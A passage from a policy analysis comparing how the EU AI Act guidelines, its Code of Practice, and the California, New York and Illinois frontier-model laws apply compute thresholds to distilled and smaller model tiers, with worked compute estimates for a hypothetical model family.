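The small model is below the threshold, but the Commission can still designate it as posing a systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. A cheap tier with many users might qualify because of its impact.

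### When two versions are the same model in the EU

In the Commission's view, a model begins with the large pre-training run that builds its general abilities, and everything the company does downstream of that run belongs to the same model, whatever the product names. Fable and Mythos share their weights, so they are one model. A new version of Sol would be the same model as the last if OpenAI built both from one pre-training run.

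Another company that changes a model becomes the provider of a new model only if it uses more than about a third of the original training compute, which would be 10²⁶ operations for the invented flagship. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's summary, notes that this test does not apply to the original provider, whose later work on a model is "never a new model".

It is debatable whether a distilled tier counts as part of the flagship's model. The Commission says it chose a broad definition because techniques such as distillation make it hard to separate one model from another. Distillation also depends on the flagship's pre-training, so one could call it downstream. On that reading, all three tiers are one model, and the systemic-risk duties apply to the small tier too.

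The argument against treating the tiers as one model is that each smaller tier started from random weights and had its own large pre-training run. The Commission also tells companies not to count the operations used to train the parent model in distillation. This exclusion would have little effect for a company distilling its own flagship if the parent and the distilled model were always the same model. But it applies "whether or not the parent model coincides with the concerned model", so the Commission evidently thinks they are sometimes the same.

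The narrower reading seems better for the invented family, because both students were trained from scratch on tens of trillions of tokens. The broader reading suits a tier that a company makes by pruning its flagship. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

If the tiers are separate models, the company needs documentation and a training summary for each, and a risk assessment for each one with systemic risk. It can still use one copyright policy for the whole family and develop some safeguards once for all the models.

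### How synthetic data changes the count

The small model's status also depends on what computation counts as training. The Commission generally counts all computation that contributes to a model's capabilities. If a company trains on synthetic data, it must count the computation used to generate that data, including any samples it discarded, unless the data is publicly accessible.

Generating a token takes roughly 2 operations per parameter, about a third of the computation needed to train on one. The hypothetical flagship therefore uses about 2 trillion operations per token. If it generated 2.5 trillion private tokens for the small model, that would add 5 × 10²⁴ operations and double the small model's total to 10²⁵. Any more would put the small model over the threshold. If the company kept only a tenth of those tokens, the 250 billion it used would make up less than 1 percent of the small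 model's training text.

| How the company makes the small model | Operations that count in the EU |
|---|---|
| Trains it on public text only | 5 × 10²⁴ |
| Has the flagship generate 2.5 trillion private tokens as part of the training data | 10²⁵ |
| Uses the same generated tokens but publishes them | 5 × 10²⁴ |
| Prunes the flagship, then trains the result with 5 × 10²⁴ operations | 3.05 × 10²⁶ |

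The last figure is so high because the Commission counts the work that went into any weights a company reuses. The third row shows a possible loophole. A company could keep a small model below the threshold by publishing its synthetic data, though competitors could then train on it too.

Distillation on the flagship's probabilities is harder to classify. The company can leave out the computation used to train the flagship, but the flagship also has to process the small model's training text to produce the probabilities. The Commission's examples do not mention this processing. The general rule suggests that it counts, since the small model learns from the results. If the flagship processed all 28 trillion of the small model's training tokens, this would add about 5.6 × 10²⁵ operations, 11 times as many as the small model's own training. Processing a tenth of the tokens would put the small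 model slightly over the threshold.

### Lighter duties for "similarly safe or safer" models

A company can show that it meets the systemic-risk duties by following the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (safety chapter led by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) or by persuading the Commission that another method is adequate. The Code has lighter requirements for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The reasoning resembles carrying over a flagship's rule-out, and the company applies it to each systemic risk separately. The table shows how the main conditions would apply if the company used its flagship as the reference for the middle model.

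| Condition | What the company would need |
|---|---|
| The reference model has met the Code's requirements | A full assessment that found the flagship's risk acceptable |
| The company knows enough about the reference model | Details of its design, abilities, behavior and safeguards, which are easy to get for its own flagship |
| The new model creates no materially different way for the harm to happen | A fresh look at how people could misuse the middle model |
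| The new model scores no higher on relevant benchmarks | Test results for both models |
| No known difference between the models would raise the risk | A comparison of their design, behavior and safeguards |

A model that meets the conditions does not need independent external evaluation, according to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* adds that the company may not have to publish summaries of its safety framework and model report.

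Real model families would not always pass. If OpenAI used GPT‑5.6 Sol as the reference for Luna in cybersecurity, it would have to explain why Luna's lack of activation classifiers does not raise the risk. For biology, it would have to account for Terra's high score on the laboratory questions. Comparing the models separately for each risk would at least let a company claim the lighter treatment for one field but not another.

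These conditions are stricter than a simple ranking by capability because they also cover behavior and safeguards. But they exempt lower tiers from outside testing, even though those tiers already have the least independent evidence. METR's (2025) template for company safety frameworks includes a section on such models, where companies can state in advance how they will make the comparison.

### California, New York and Illinois

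California's *SB 53* (2025) took effect on 1 January 2026. It defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, regardless of how the model ranks against others. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification.

A company must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new frontier model, giving the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. A company with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk and the role of outside evaluators. A system card can serve as the report. The company also needs a public safety framework, and must report critical safety incidents involving its frontier models within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger.

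A "substantially modified" version of a frontier model also needs a new report, but the law leaves each large company to explain in its framework how it decides whether a change is substantial. If GPT‑5.6 Sol is a frontier model under the law, OpenAI's own criteria determined whether the August update needed a new report.

In the invented family, only the flagship clearly meets California's definition. The middle model would meet it if the company used more than 6 × 10²⁵ further operations on reinforcement learning. A pruned copy of the flagship would meet it from the start, because the flagship's original training run counts toward the threshold.

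SB 53 mentions neither distillation nor synthetic data. The more natural reading is that distillation creates a new model rather than modifying the flagship, and a company would probably argue this. But a regulator could argue that computing the flagship's output probabilities is part of the new model's training run. On that view, if the flagship processed all 33 trillion of the middle model's training tokens, the middle model's total compute would be about 1.06 × 10²⁶ operations, just over the threshold. By the same calculation, the small model's total would be about 6 × 10²⁵, which is below it.

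SB 53's whistleblower rules do apply to the smaller tiers, because they refer to foundation models, a category with no computing threshold. If an employee who manages safety risks at the invented company reasonably believes that the small model creates a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, the company may not punish that employee for telling the state's attorney general. This protection applies even though the company need not publish a transparency report on the model.

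New York's original bill went further by also covering any model distilled from a frontier model if the computing for the distilled model cost more than $5 million, according to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. JD Supra explains that "knowledge distillation" meant using a larger model, or its output, to train a smaller one with similar capabilities.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed an amended law on 27 March 2026, and Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) confirms that it removed the distillation clause. The definition in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* now closely follows California's. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* concludes that distilled models are outside the law. That is true of most distilled models, but one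 whose own training took more than 10²⁶ operations would still count.

The amendment also weakens the argument that California's definition covers distilled models. If that definition already covered them, New York would have had less reason to write a separate clause. This is only indirect evidence, because New York's choice doesn't establish what California's legislature intended.

New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires transparency reports similar to California's, but gives companies only 72 hours to report most critical safety incidents. Hochul's amendment removed whistleblower rules like California's, along with a yearly outside audit.

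Illinois became the first state to require independent audits of frontier models when its governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The law, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) gives the start dates as 1 January 2027 for disclosure and whistleblower duties, and 1 January 2028 for the safety framework and audit.

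### Which duties reach each tier

| Duty | Flagship | Middle | Small |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU documentation, copyright policy and training summary | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| EU systemic-risk duties | Yes | Yes, unless the Commission accepts an exemption | Disputed |
| California transparency report | Yes | Probably not | No |
| California whistleblower protection | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| New York transparency report, from 2027 | Yes | Probably not | No |
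| Illinois transparency report, from 2027 | Yes | Probably not | No |
| Illinois yearly audit, from 2028 | Yes | Probably not | No |

The two systems differ most in how they treat the middle model. In the EU, the company has to assess the model's systemic risks unless it wins an exemption. In the three states, the company can probably release the model without publishing any assessment of catastrophic risk.

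The small model's status in the EU depends on how the company made it and how the Commission interprets its own guidelines. Outsiders would struggle to check that status because companies disclose so little about training. A company that notifies the Commission has to estimate the total training compute and explain its method, but a company that believes its small model is below the threshold has no reason to notify.

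### Whether computing thresholds catch distilled models

A computing threshold counts the operations used to train one model, but a distilled model gets part of its ability from the training of another. Two models could therefore be equally dangerous despite very different training totals. OpenAI rates Luna as High in biology and cybersecurity, and Anthropic treats Haiku 5.5 as a CB‑1 model. If either took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, California would not require a transparency report for it, despite the developer's concerns.

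Supporters of a threshold can reply that the law still applies to the company through its flagship, and that if the flagship lacks a dangerous ability, weaker models usually lack it too. But when the flagship has the ability, its test results can't rule it out in smaller models, and its report need not cover the smaller models' safeguards. A company could still release a small model without a system card, as OpenAI did with GPT‑4.1 mini and nano.

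Adding the teacher's training compute to the student's would cover far too many models. A student trained with 10²² operations on the invented flagship's outputs would count as a model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations, the same as the flagship. Many hobbyists and small companies would have to follow rules meant for the largest developers. The Commission also points out that public synthetic data may be indistinguishable from other public data, so a developer might not know that its model had a teacher.

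New York's original clause addressed this by setting a minimum cost. Suppose a chip can perform 989 trillion operations per second at its peak, runs at half that rate and costs $2 an hour. The Commission uses the first two figures in one of its examples. The middle model would cost about $45 million to train and the small one about $5.6 million, so the clause would have covered both. At $1.50 an hour, the small model would cost $4.2 million and fall outside the clause. A minimum cost exempts hobbyists, but it also excludes small models as computing gets cheaper.

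Thresholds can also cover too many models. In a statement on the Future of Life Institute's AI Act website, the chairs who drafted the EU's Code say they wrote its safety chapter for about 5 to 15 companies. They think the Act's threshold of 10²⁵ operations may have been appropriate when it passed but doubt it will remain so. The states' higher threshold may have the same problem. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* cites projections that about 30 models will exceed 10²⁶ operations by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

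Raising the threshold would spare models that are no longer advanced, but it would also leave out more distilled ones. The EU's power to designate a model below the threshold is a better answer because it depends on the model's capabilities and impact. Designation is slower, though, because the Commission has to learn about the model and build a case, whereas a company can estimate training compute before training starts. The Commission calls training compute an "imperfect proxy" for capability but considers it the most suitable measure for now. It makes sense to keep the threshold as an automatic trigger and use designation for the small models it misses.

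California's SB 53 includes a finding that models behind the frontier may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and need further legislation. The state's Department of Technology must recommend any changes to the law's definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. It must consider whether companies can tell in advance that the law will apply to them and whether outsiders can verify that it does. A threshold based on training compute lets companies tell in advance, but it is hard for outsiders to verify.

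Other decisions in 2026 have mostly not changed how the law treats distilled models. New York dropped its distillation clause, and Illinois later adopted California's approach. Crowell & Moring also describe a federal executive order that sets up a voluntary system for frontier models and lets the director of the National Security Agency set the computing threshold. New York's new oversight office can consider additional reporting requirements, but it is doubtful that it could apply them to models outside the law's definition.

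California's SB 53 requires a framework only for frontier models, so companies largely decide whether their compliance documents cover smaller tiers. A document such as Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework can satisfy the law without covering them. If a company does include them, California can fine it up to $1 million for each failure to follow its own framework. This gives companies a reason to put promises about small models in a separate voluntary policy, where breaking them would not carry that penalty.
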